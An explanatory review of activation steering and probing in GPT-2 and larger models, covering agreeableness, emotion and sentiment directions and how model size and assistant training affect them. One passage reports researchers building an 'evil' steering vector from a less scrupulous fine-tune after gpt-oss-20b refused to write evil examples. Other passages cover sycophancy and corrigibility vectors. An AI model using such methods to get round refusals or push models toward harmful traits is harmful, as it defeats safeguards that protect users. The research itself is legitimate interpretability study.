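# Whether small language models such as GPT-2 contain steerable behavioural directions, and how model size matters

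## What it means for a model to have a steerable direction

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. The prompt and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Researchers have used such vectors on models with billions of parameters to make text more positive, more compliant or less toxic. It is less clear how well this works on much smaller models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Because it runs on ordinary hardware, it remains a common first subject for interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output.

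Suppose someone adds a vector for agreeableness to GPT-2's activations and sees no useful effect. GPT-2 may not represent agreeableness at all. It may represent it in a form that the vector doesn't capture, or represent it without using it to produce text. Or the experimenter may have scaled the vector up too far and made the text incoherent. These explanations have different consequences for studying behaviour in small models, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

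### The residual stream

GPT-2 is a transformer, like most language models since. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds it to the current vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer and a rescaling step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well the final vector lines up with a stored vector for that token, and gives tokens with higher scores higher probabilities.

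This design makes steering possible. The stream does no processing of its own, and what goes into it stays there until a later layer removes it, so a vector that an experimenter adds before layer 6 is available to every layer from 6 onwards. The individual coordinates have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept, and it is more natural to look for a direction, meaning some fixed combination of all the coordinates.

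### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its representation space, so that moving further along the direction expresses the concept more strongly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives as examples whether a text is in French or English, whether it is in the past or present tense, and whether it describes a male or female person. A behavioural direction would encode a general way of acting, such as agreeableness.

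In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong form. For example, the smallest GPT-2 arranges the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form can't be refuted, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the feature was not one of those represented as directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test inputs. One could ask, for example, whether the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has a direction for agreeableness at its sixth layer on a given set of prompts.

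Whether researchers find a direction can depend on how they define the feature. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers trained a small GPT on records of the board game Othello and then looked for the board in its activations. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, someone who tests only one definition of agreeableness on GPT-2 could miss a direction that another definition would reveal.

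### Making a vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts from contrastive pairs, two prompts that differ in the concept of interest and as little else as possible. The experimenter runs both prompts through the model, records the residual stream h at a chosen layer and position, and takes the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

This is the difference-in-means vector. To steer, the experimenter runs the model on a new prompt and, at the same layer, replaces h with

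h′ = h + a·v

where a is the steering strength. A negative a pushes away from the concept. Teaching material such as Northeastern University's *Week 2* now presents both formulas as standard.

The averaging is meant to cancel what the prompts have in common and what varies between them by accident. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter, which stood for the behaviour in one prompt and its opposite in the other. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, as in the "Love" minus "Hate" vector that they added to the largest GPT-2. A single pair is faster to try, but the resulting vector includes every accidental difference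 between the two prompts.

The length of a·v as a fraction of the length of h is a better measure of steering strength across models than a alone. The lengths of v and h vary with the model and the layer, so a = 5 can be a large change relative to h in one model and a small one in another.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two coordinates. Its values are (3,1) and (5,1) on two agreeable prompts, and (1,2) and (1,0) on two disagreeable prompts. The averages are (4,1) and (1,1), so the difference between them is v = (3,0). If a new prompt produces the state (2,4), adding 0.5v changes it to (3.5,4).

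The effect on the output depends on how the model scores its words. Suppose the score of "gladly" is the first coordinate and the score of "Tuesday" is the second, so the directions for the two words are (1,0) and (0,1). The push then raises the score of "gladly" by 1.5 and leaves the score of "Tuesday" unchanged. If these are the only two words, and the model turns scores into probabilities in the standard way (exponentiate, then divide by the total), the results at different strengths are as follows.

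| Steering strength a | State | Score of "gladly" | Score of "Tuesday" | Probability of "gladly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,4) | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | (3.5,4) | 3.5 | 4 | 38% |
| 2 | (8,4) | 8 | 4 | 98% |

A direction can be readable from a model's states without steering its output. If every word in the vocabulary instead took its score from the second coordinate, no value of a would affect the output. The agreeable and disagreeable states would still be as easy to separate as before, since the first coordinate is above 2 in one group and below 2 in the other.

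The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. At a = 2, the push is longer than the original state, and the model produces "gladly" in almost any context, even where the sentence needs a day of the week.

Real models have further layers between the point of injection and the output, and those layers can turn a push in one direction into an effect in another. The example still partly applies to them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) multiplied steering vectors directly by the models' output weights. The resulting score for the target word correlated with the actual steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that carry a task instruction and steer with over 90% accuracy, even though the same multiplication yields an incoherent set of words. Later layers must produce the steering effect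 in those cases.

### Readable, steerable, coherent

"GPT-2 has a direction for agreeableness" can mean three separate things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Having a steerable direction can mean that the concept is readable from the model's activations. To test this, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept in recorded activations, then measure its accuracy on new text. Lee and colleagues call this readability "representation formation" and distinguish it from "representation use", which is whether the rest of the network uses the information. A probe cannot establish use because it is not part of the model's computation.

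It can also mean that adding the direction changes the model's behaviour. To test this, the experimenter adds the direction and measures steerability, the change in a behavioural score per unit of steering strength. The experiment needs a control because any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If these change the agreeableness score as much as the steering vector does, the effect is not specific to the steering vector.

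Finally, it can mean that the steered text is still fluent, still responds to its prompt, and has changed in agreeableness and not in some neighbouring quality. Park and colleagues include part of this in their definition of an intervention, which must change the target concept without changing others. In published results, steering often changes the behaviour but makes the text worse in other ways, which the behavioural score alone would not show. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and its relevance to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text of Llama 2 Chat, so they restricted the range they used.

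Experiments have shown that information can be readable from a model's activations at layers where steering has no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters, Billa trained a small nonlinear network that could recover the right answer from the middle layers for most prompts in all five task families he tried, including arithmetic and geography. Steering at those layers did nothing, and it worked only near the end of the network. On medical reasoning questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it.

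There is also a mathematical reason to be wary of using a probe's weights as a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that the two are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose someone doubles the scale of the first coordinate in the two-dimensional model and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. The steering vector (3,0) becomes (6,0), but a probe with weights (1,0) becomes (0.5,0), because it has to shrink to give the same reading. Adding a probe's weights to the stream as a steering vector therefore relies on an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles. It may work, but the probe's accuracy does not show that it will.

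### What counts as small

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2, which they trained on text from millions of web pages. It comes in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and the largest, GPT-2-XL, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, according to the notes in *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*. (Those notes put the smallest model at 117 million parameters, an early miscount that OpenAI later corrected. It is the same model.)

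The comparison models have at least 7 billion parameters, which makes them at least 56 times the size of the smallest GPT-2. However, GPT-2-XL has more layers than Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Width probably matters more than depth for steering, because a narrow residual stream has fewer directions to share among concepts, and models appear to represent several concepts in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

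These models also differ in how they were trained. The Microsoft Azure model card, *gpt2*, describes GPT-2 as trained on raw text, without human labels, to guess the next word, which makes it a base model. When given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer, more questions or a rude reply. Most of the larger models in steering experiments are instruction-tuned, meaning that after the same kind of training, their developers trained them further to follow requests and act as an assistant. Panickssery and colleagues worked mainly with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned this way using human feedback.

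If an agreeableness vector changes the behaviour of Llama 2 Chat but not of GPT-2, the cause could be model size or chat tuning, and this comparison does not show which. Tuning might well matter a great deal for a trait, since it gives the model one fairly constant character whose manner a vector can shift. A cleaner test holds the training fixed and varies the size, as Billa did with five Pythia base models ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

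### From words to traits

Some targets require much more of a model than others. A word or topic is the easiest. One can check a wedding vector by counting wedding words, and the vector mostly just has to make a few related words more likely. Sentiment is harder because it belongs to a whole passage, though classifiers judge it reliably and it still depends largely on vocabulary. Emotion is harder again because it has more categories and involves who is feeling what. A personality trait is the hardest. This order is based on reasoning about what each target requires, not on measurement, but it matters for interpreting the GPT-2 results because steering a model towards weddings is little evidence that it can be steered towards a personality trait.

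Agreeableness, in personality psychology, is the tendency to be cooperative, trusting and considerate. Word choice does not reliably indicate it. A reply such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful, take my car" is highly agreeable but contains negative words, while a cheerful boast at a friend's expense is disagreeable despite its positive tone. If the contrastive pairs set warm sentences against hostile ones, the vector may encode little besides positive sentiment, and a test that rewards pleasant wording will not detect this. A trait must also appear across many situations, so the model has to keep the speaker's character consistent between sentences and write coherently enough to show a choice between helping and refusing. A small base model may be unable to do either, even before anyone adds a vector.

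Size and tuning do not guarantee that steering works either. Of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues tested, the closest to agreeableness is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the sycophancy vector added. The vector was meant to raise this probability, which had plenty of room to rise. The same procedure raised the score for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or change, from 0.57 to 0.83. If steering had little effect on a trait in GPT-2, that would therefore not by itself suggest that the model's size was the cause.

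## Agreeableness and emotion directions in billion-parameter models

Researchers have used steering vectors to change agreeableness in models of 4 to 24 billion parameters. They have been better at lowering it than raising it, partly because developers had already trained these models to be agreeable. Emotions are easier to steer, though doing so makes the text somewhat less fluent. A weak result on GPT-2 will look like a failure next to these results, so it matters how the researchers made their vectors and what they counted as success.

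Most of them use the Big Five, the standard scheme in personality psychology, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). A common questionnaire has ten statements per trait, and people rate how much they agree with each. The agreeableness statements include "I take time out for others" and, scored in reverse, "I insult people".

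### A trait direction in a 70-billion-parameter model

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They needed activations labelled with trait scores, so they had the model fill in the questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, with a short explanation for every answer. For "I feel little concern for others", it answered "disagree" as Tony Soprano and "strongly agree" as Logan Roy from *Succession*. They used the answers to score each character on each trait. They then told the model to respond in keeping with a character's explanations, asked it ten unrelated questions, and recorded the residual stream at every layer.

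They averaged the states of all characters who had the same score s on a trait, and fitted a linear regression at each layer:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the averaged state, b is a constant, and the weights w are the trait direction. This method uses the whole range of scores, whereas a difference-in-means vector uses only two groups. But w consists of probe weights, so the earlier warning about steering with them applies.

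A good fit would prove little by itself, because ten statements scored from one to five allow only 41 different totals, and a regression with thousands of coordinates can match so few averaged states almost regardless of their scores. Frising and Balcells got better evidence by testing the directions on adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. They told the model to answer in keeping with an adjective and measured how far the state at the last token of the prompt lay along that trait's direction. The high and low adjectives separated cleanly for all five traits, best in the middle to late layers.

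The directions do not depend on the questionnaire's wording. They may still reflect only the meaning of a word the model has just read, rather than a disposition to behave as that word describes.

The steering results were weaker. Frising and Balcells added the directions at the last token of the prompt, across all layers, and found that strengths above 0.4 or below -0.4 produced gibberish. They did not score fluency more finely. In their main test, on extraversion, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half introverted and half extraverted. Vectors built from the average over the prompt moved its choices from one half to the other in steps. Vectors built from the last token did not steer reliably, even though last-token directions had separated the adjectives.

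Steering also made no observable difference at any strength when the prompt described an extraverted person. In open-ended answers, such as a reply to a dissatisfied customer, Frising and Balcells saw little change, though they did not measure it numerically and note that personality might show only subtly in such text.

### Agreeableness with and without steering

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report scores for agreeableness itself in five instruction-tuned models. They took thousands of replies labelled high or low in the trait and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at each layer. They then combined the layers, giving more weight to those that best separated the two groups, and kept only the part of the result that lay in a small set of directions shared by all five personality traits.

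They injected the vector at two layers. One was fixed for each trait, chosen in advance by how much a tiny push there changed the model's next-word probabilities. The other was chosen separately for each prompt. In Llama-3-8B, using both layers nearly doubled the gap in agreeableness between steering up and steering down, from 1.7 points with either layer alone to 3.2.

The models answered questionnaire items in their own words, as if in an interview, and a GPT model rated each answer from 1 to 5. Bhandari and colleagues used the largest steering strength that kept average fluency at or above 3.5 out of 5.

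| Model | Agreeableness, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | Fluency, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

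These are large effects on a scale that spans only four points. But in every model, at least two thirds of the movement is downward, and in Qwen the upward push slightly lowered the score. One test question asks about a friend who promised to help with a move and turned up late. The answer steered up expresses gladness that he arrived, while the answer steered down includes "I don't need anyone's help". The effect doesn't grow with model size in this group. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma's score moved about as far as the 24-billion-parameter Mistral's, but the models come from different families and the steering strengths varied.

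The fluency scores need some caution because the judge prompt that Bhandari and colleagues print under the name "fluency" is for rating the trait. They probably printed the wrong prompt, since the two sets of scores differ far too much to have come from the same one (for example, 1.3 and 3.9 for Llama steered down).

Fluency scores also don't reflect some kinds of damage. Steering Ministral-8B towards agreeableness cut its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice reasoning test, from 83% to 75%, while its fluency score fell by only 0.2. Llama-3-8B, which Bhandari and colleagues steered less strongly on this test, stayed at 84%.

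### Which vectors work

*The Steerable Self*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three interventions on small instruction-tuned Llama models. Adding a difference-in-means vector raised the average judge score for the Big Five traits by about 25% at the best layer, and the effect followed the steering strength in both directions. The other two interventions were adding a probe's weights and ablation, which removes the part of the model's state along the direction. Neither reliably shifted behaviour, even though both had the same peak layers as the difference-in-means vector.

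The ablation result is perhaps the less surprising of the two, because ablation can only remove what is already there, and an ordinary question may put little of the trait into the residual stream. The failure of the probe weights is a practical case of the problem that Yao and colleagues described mathematically.

Meta's smallest instruction-tuned Llama model has about 1.2 billion parameters, ten times as many as the smallest GPT-2 but slightly fewer than GPT-2-XL. If the effect holds in that model, it would be hard to attribute a failure on GPT-2-XL to parameter count alone.

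Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, are more critical of difference-in-means vectors. They compared them, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences describing a high and a low reaction to the same situation, looked for features that were active mainly on the high or the low sentences, and kept those that also changed the model's answers when added.

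The difference-in-means vectors steered agreeableness in both directions. For extraversion and conscientiousness, they strengthened only one end of the trait and left about 20% of the test questions without a valid answer. When they were used to steer neuroticism, the model produced almost no meaningful output. The sparse-autoencoder features steered most traits in both directions and barely degraded the answers.

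This comparison probably favours the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues chose its features partly because they steered well, but did not select the difference-in-means vectors this way. They also applied those vectors at a fixed strength of 2, following earlier practice on Llama 2, and that strength may be far too large for this model. The neuroticism result may therefore reflect the strength more than the vector.

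One feature found in the selection step was active on 88% of the highly conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, so it detected conscientiousness very well. But steering with it from −5 to +5 left the model's answers almost unchanged.

### A warmer tone or more agreeable behaviour

A judge that rates answers for kindness and empathy may be rewarding a pleasant tone. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier to check because it uses three personality tests. The first was a multiple-choice questionnaire. In the second, TRAIT, the model gave advice on everyday situations and GPT-4o scored its answers. The third was a classifier trained on human essays, which estimated personality from writing style.

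On the questionnaire, injected vectors did poorly for agreeableness. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this to the vector carrying warmth and positive feeling, which changes the tone but doesn't consistently produce the prosocial commitments that the test scores as agreeable. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure tone and commitment separately. It fits a finding by Bhandari and colleagues, whose agreeableness and neuroticism vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.55, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Adding their agreeableness vector therefore also pushes the model away from anxiety and bad moods.

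The sample answers show that steering in opposite directions can produce advice so similar that, without labels, it would be hard to tell which answer was meant to be disagreeable. One TRAIT question concerns Taden, who isn't doing his share of a group project. The model steered towards agreeableness advises raising the matter respectfully, either one-on-one or in the group. Steered the other way, it advises a private conversation about the effect on the project and clear expectations for the future.

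Some evidence suggests that steering can change more than wording. Zhang and colleagues tested their steered model on SocialEval, a set of tasks on social skills. The agreeableness feature improved results on anger management and ethical competence but slightly worsened them on tasks that require looking after one's own interests. Psychologists report a similar trade-off in agreeable people, and a vector that only made the wording more cheerful would be unlikely to produce it. However, these results are answers to test questions, and they came from a different kind of vector.

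Steering a model towards agreeableness can also have unwanted effects. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that injecting the agreeableness vector into Llama-3.1-8B made it more willing to agree with stereotypes. This is recognisable as agreeableness, but someone who wanted a kinder model would not count it as a success.

### The ceiling from assistant training

The unsteered scores in the table run from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. Developers train assistant models to be helpful and considerate, so the models start near the top of the agreeableness scale and have little room to rise. Bhandari and colleagues list this as a failure mode of their method and give Llama's 4.2 as an example. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspect the same cause, because agreeableness on TRAIT was hard to shift even with strongly worded instructions.

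The ceiling explains only part of the asymmetry. Upward steering raised Llama-3-8B's score by 0.3 of a possible 0.8 points (about 40%), while downward steering lowered it by 2.9 of a possible 3.2 (about 90%). In the other models, upward steering covered at most two thirds of the available range and downward steering covered at least 70%. Either the top of the scale is harder to reach, or assistant training leaves less for the vector to add. Llama 2 also failed to become more sycophantic despite having plenty of headroom, which suggests that something besides the ceiling can block upward steering.

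Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for this pattern across 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They made each vector by instructing the model to show the trait or avoid it, then taking the difference in means over its replies. A judge scored the steered text from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at full steering strength. A trait was "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and "intractable" if it started low and stayed there or if they couldn't make a usable vector.

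Many traits close to agreeableness were natural in both models, including empathy, patience, gentleness and keeping the peace. Steering shifted exaggerated or undesirable styles most, and impoliteness was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B. So the models respond most when the vector pushes them away from how they were trained to behave.

A model may still have a direction for a trait labelled "natural". Zeng and colleagues added vectors but did not systematically test subtracting them, so a working direction for empathy would show no effect if the score was already at its maximum. Data from Bhandari and colleagues suggest that much of the effect would come from subtraction. Zeng and colleagues also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, and they used gpt-oss-20b both as the judge and as one of the models tested.

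A model can have a direction for a trait even when the standard method fails to find it. The method failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples. Zeng and colleagues instead made the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original model. The evil score rose to about 62 at the best setting, although individual replies varied greatly.

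GPT-2 would fail at the same step for a different reason, since it can't follow an instruction to be agreeable in one set of replies and disagreeable in another. The experimenter has to supply the contrasting text. But GPT-2 has had no assistant training, so there is no reason to expect it to start at 4.2 out of 5. An agreeableness vector might therefore have more room to raise the score in GPT-2 than in Llama.

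### Emotions

Emotions avoid some of these difficulties. An assistant model isn't normally furious or grief-stricken, so steering has room to increase these emotions, and a reader can usually tell whether a passage is angry. The reference point for large models is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, which covers 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later studies have tried to repeat it in small models, including GPT-2.

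Claude, like Llama 2 Chat, differs from GPT-2 in both size and assistant training, so a comparison mixes the two effects. Anthropic also hasn't published Claude's parameter count or its weights, and without the weights outside researchers can't check the results with their own vectors.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested open models on up to eight emotions, including anger, fear, joy and sadness. They built the vectors from text that people had labelled by emotion and injected them at two layers near the middle of the network or somewhat later. The models then described feelings, invented memories and continued ambiguous scenes. GPT-4o judged which emotion each reply expressed and rated fluency and coherence out of 5. These are the settings for each model that came closest to 75% success, or those with the highest reported success where none came close.

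| Model | Steering strength | Replies with the intended emotion | Fluency, unsteered → steered | Coherence, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1,800 | 65.8% | 4.5 → 2.6 | 4.4 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 71.9% | 4.6 → 2.7 | 4.3 → 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 74.6% | 5.0 → 4.3 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 74.6% | 4.7 → 3.5 | 4.6 → 2.8 |

The vectors work, but they make the text less fluent. These four models don't establish a trend with size. The two smallest lost the most fluency, as would be expected if small models were harder to steer cleanly, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family at the same success rate.

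All these vectors had the same length before scaling, so Gemma needed a push hundreds of times longer than Llama's.

In one example, the damage builds up as the strength of a sadness vector increases. The prompt for Llama-3.1-8B is "Carlos noticed Dana whispering. Carlos felt ...". At a strength of 2, the model describes unease and a pang of insecurity. At 3.5, Carlos is lonely and thinks he is missing out. At 5, the pronouns no longer match, and the whispering "made him feel like I'm all alone".

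In these experiments, probe weights worked as well as difference-in-means vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the same layers and strength, probe weights produced the intended emotion in 74.5% of replies and difference-in-means vectors in 74.6%. This conflicts with the result in *The Steerable Self*, so probe weights evidently can steer some targets in some models. Prompting the same model with a few examples of emotional writing worked better than either method, reaching 87% and keeping fluency at 4.6.

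### Why GPT-2 may be unable to take the test

Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and it is tempting to give GPT-2 the same ones. A common source is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of test statements for many traits, including agreeableness. Steering researchers often turn these into a choice between two letters. With a statement from the Big Five questionnaire, an item looks like this:

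> Is the following statement something you would say?
> "I take time out for others."
> (A) Yes
> (B) No

The score is the probability the model assigns to the agreeable letter, here A, compared with the other letter. It is meaningful only if the model treats the text as a question to answer, takes "you" to mean a speaker with a stable character, and connects the letter A with the word "Yes". Instruction tuning teaches all of this, but GPT-2 is a base model and could just as well continue the text with a third option, such as "(C) Sometimes".

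Suppose GPT-2 simply prefers the letter A and gives it 70% of the probability whatever the statement says. A careful experimenter puts the agreeable answer under A in half the items and under B in the other half. The average score is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

which looks like a model that is neither agreeable nor disagreeable. Adding a perfectly good agreeableness vector would leave the score at 0.5, because nothing in the model connects agreeableness with either letter.

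The same problem can distort the steering vector. In Panickssery and colleagues' method, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end. If the model doesn't connect the letter with the answer it stands for, each pair contributes only the difference between "A" and "B". This difference has one sign in half the pairs and the opposite sign in the other half, so it cancels in the average and leaves only noise. Steering with that noise would produce a null result even if GPT-2 had a clear direction for agreeableness.

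Steering can change even a capable model's behaviour without changing its multiple-choice answers. In one experimental setting, Banayeeanzade and colleagues injected emotion vectors into every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The intended emotion appeared in 73% of open-ended replies, and the text stayed reasonably fluent, with a score of 4.5. When the same steered model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one 1.7% of the time. A researcher who ran only the second test would have concluded that the vectors did nothing. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with GPT-2, which is worse at multiple choice even without steering.

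A fairer test of GPT-2 would have it continue text, which is what it was trained to do. The experimenter could start a story in which a neighbour asks the narrator for help, then measure whether steering makes a generous continuation more probable than a rude one of similar length and style. People could also rate GPT-2's own continuations separately for agreeableness and coherence. Neither method requires GPT-2 to describe itself. A probe doesn't need any output from GPT-2, because it uses the activations directly.

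## What probes can read out of small and large models

The clearest evidence that GPT-2 has a direction for a general quality of text comes from work on sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the smallest GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with either two positive or two negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective.

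They then computed a sentiment direction in five ways. The first two were the difference in means and the weights of a probe. The next two used no labels; one split the activations into two clusters, and the other found the direction in which the activations vary most. The last method trained a direction so that swapping the activations along it between a positive and a negative review would change the predicted word. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.024 for a random direction. Little except sentiment varies in the template, which makes the direction easier to find without labels.

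The direction also worked on ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1% of readings and asked GPT-4 to label each as positive or negative. The labels matched the direction 78 to 89% of the time, depending on the method. Even in the smallest GPT-2, the reading for a word depends on its context as well as the word itself. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word usually changed sign between layers 1 and 10.

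Tigges and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by removing the direction from Pythia-2.8B at every token and layer. They used real movie reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

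The test on the smallest GPT-2 was narrower. Tigges and colleagues identified the parts of the network that handle the template task and swapped the sentiment readings of those parts between positive and negative reviews. This reversed the prediction in 58% of cases, compared with 97% when they swapped everything those parts carried. They also added the sentiment direction to the first layer while GPT-2 continued a single positive review, and the continuations became steadily more negative as they increased its strength. They report that the text kept some coherence but give no fluency score.

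These results don't show whether the direction gets clearer in larger versions of GPT-2. In one test, Tigges and colleagues found the direction from adjectives and applied it to adverbs in an unrelated sentence. Accuracy was 84% at layer 6 of the smallest model and 95% at layer 11 of the next size up. But their results for the two largest models stop at layer 24, halfway through GPT-2-XL.

A single direction may also be a simplification. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up a similar question, keeping the event in a text fixed while varying the sentiment and how the text uses it.

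### Concepts that small models already represent

The Pythia models are useful for studying size because EleutherAI, a research group, trained them as a family. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed seven of them, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features. Each probe used k individual neurons inside the layers instead of directions in the residual stream, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. If a probe still works at k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information needed to detect the feature.

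Probes for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" gave similar results at every model size. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as the models grew. Probes for some simple text features needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may split a feature that a small model represents as one. For example, it could have separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in computer code and in angry comments. A probe for all capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents the text in more detail.

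Features in small models can also have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that disabling a single neuron that responded to French raised prediction error on French text by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Grammaticality is another concept that probes can read out without a large model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Difference-in-means directions separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across a wide range of the models, and directions derived from one kind of grammatical error often worked for other kinds.

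Emotion can also be read out of fairly small models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest signal in the middle layers of every model tested, such as layer 10 of 16 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports emotion vectors in models as small as 124 million parameters.

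But larger models seem to separate emotions better. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and Zhong probed Qwen3 and Llama-3 models for six emotions and a neutral class in about 400,000 Reddit comments. Their probes did better on larger models. Accuracy on base models was 0.69 to 0.76, within a few points of accuracy on the fine-tuned versions. This small difference helps separate the effects of size and tuning, which were mixed together in the agreeableness results. Probes can read emotion in models that have had no assistant training, so GPT-2's lack of that training is no reason to expect a probe to fail.

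### Concepts that become clearer with size

Factual knowledge improves more steadily with size. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people and works through Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, or the date of each person or work. The scores below are R², the share of variation in the true values that the probe predicts on new names, where 1 is perfect.

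| What the probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
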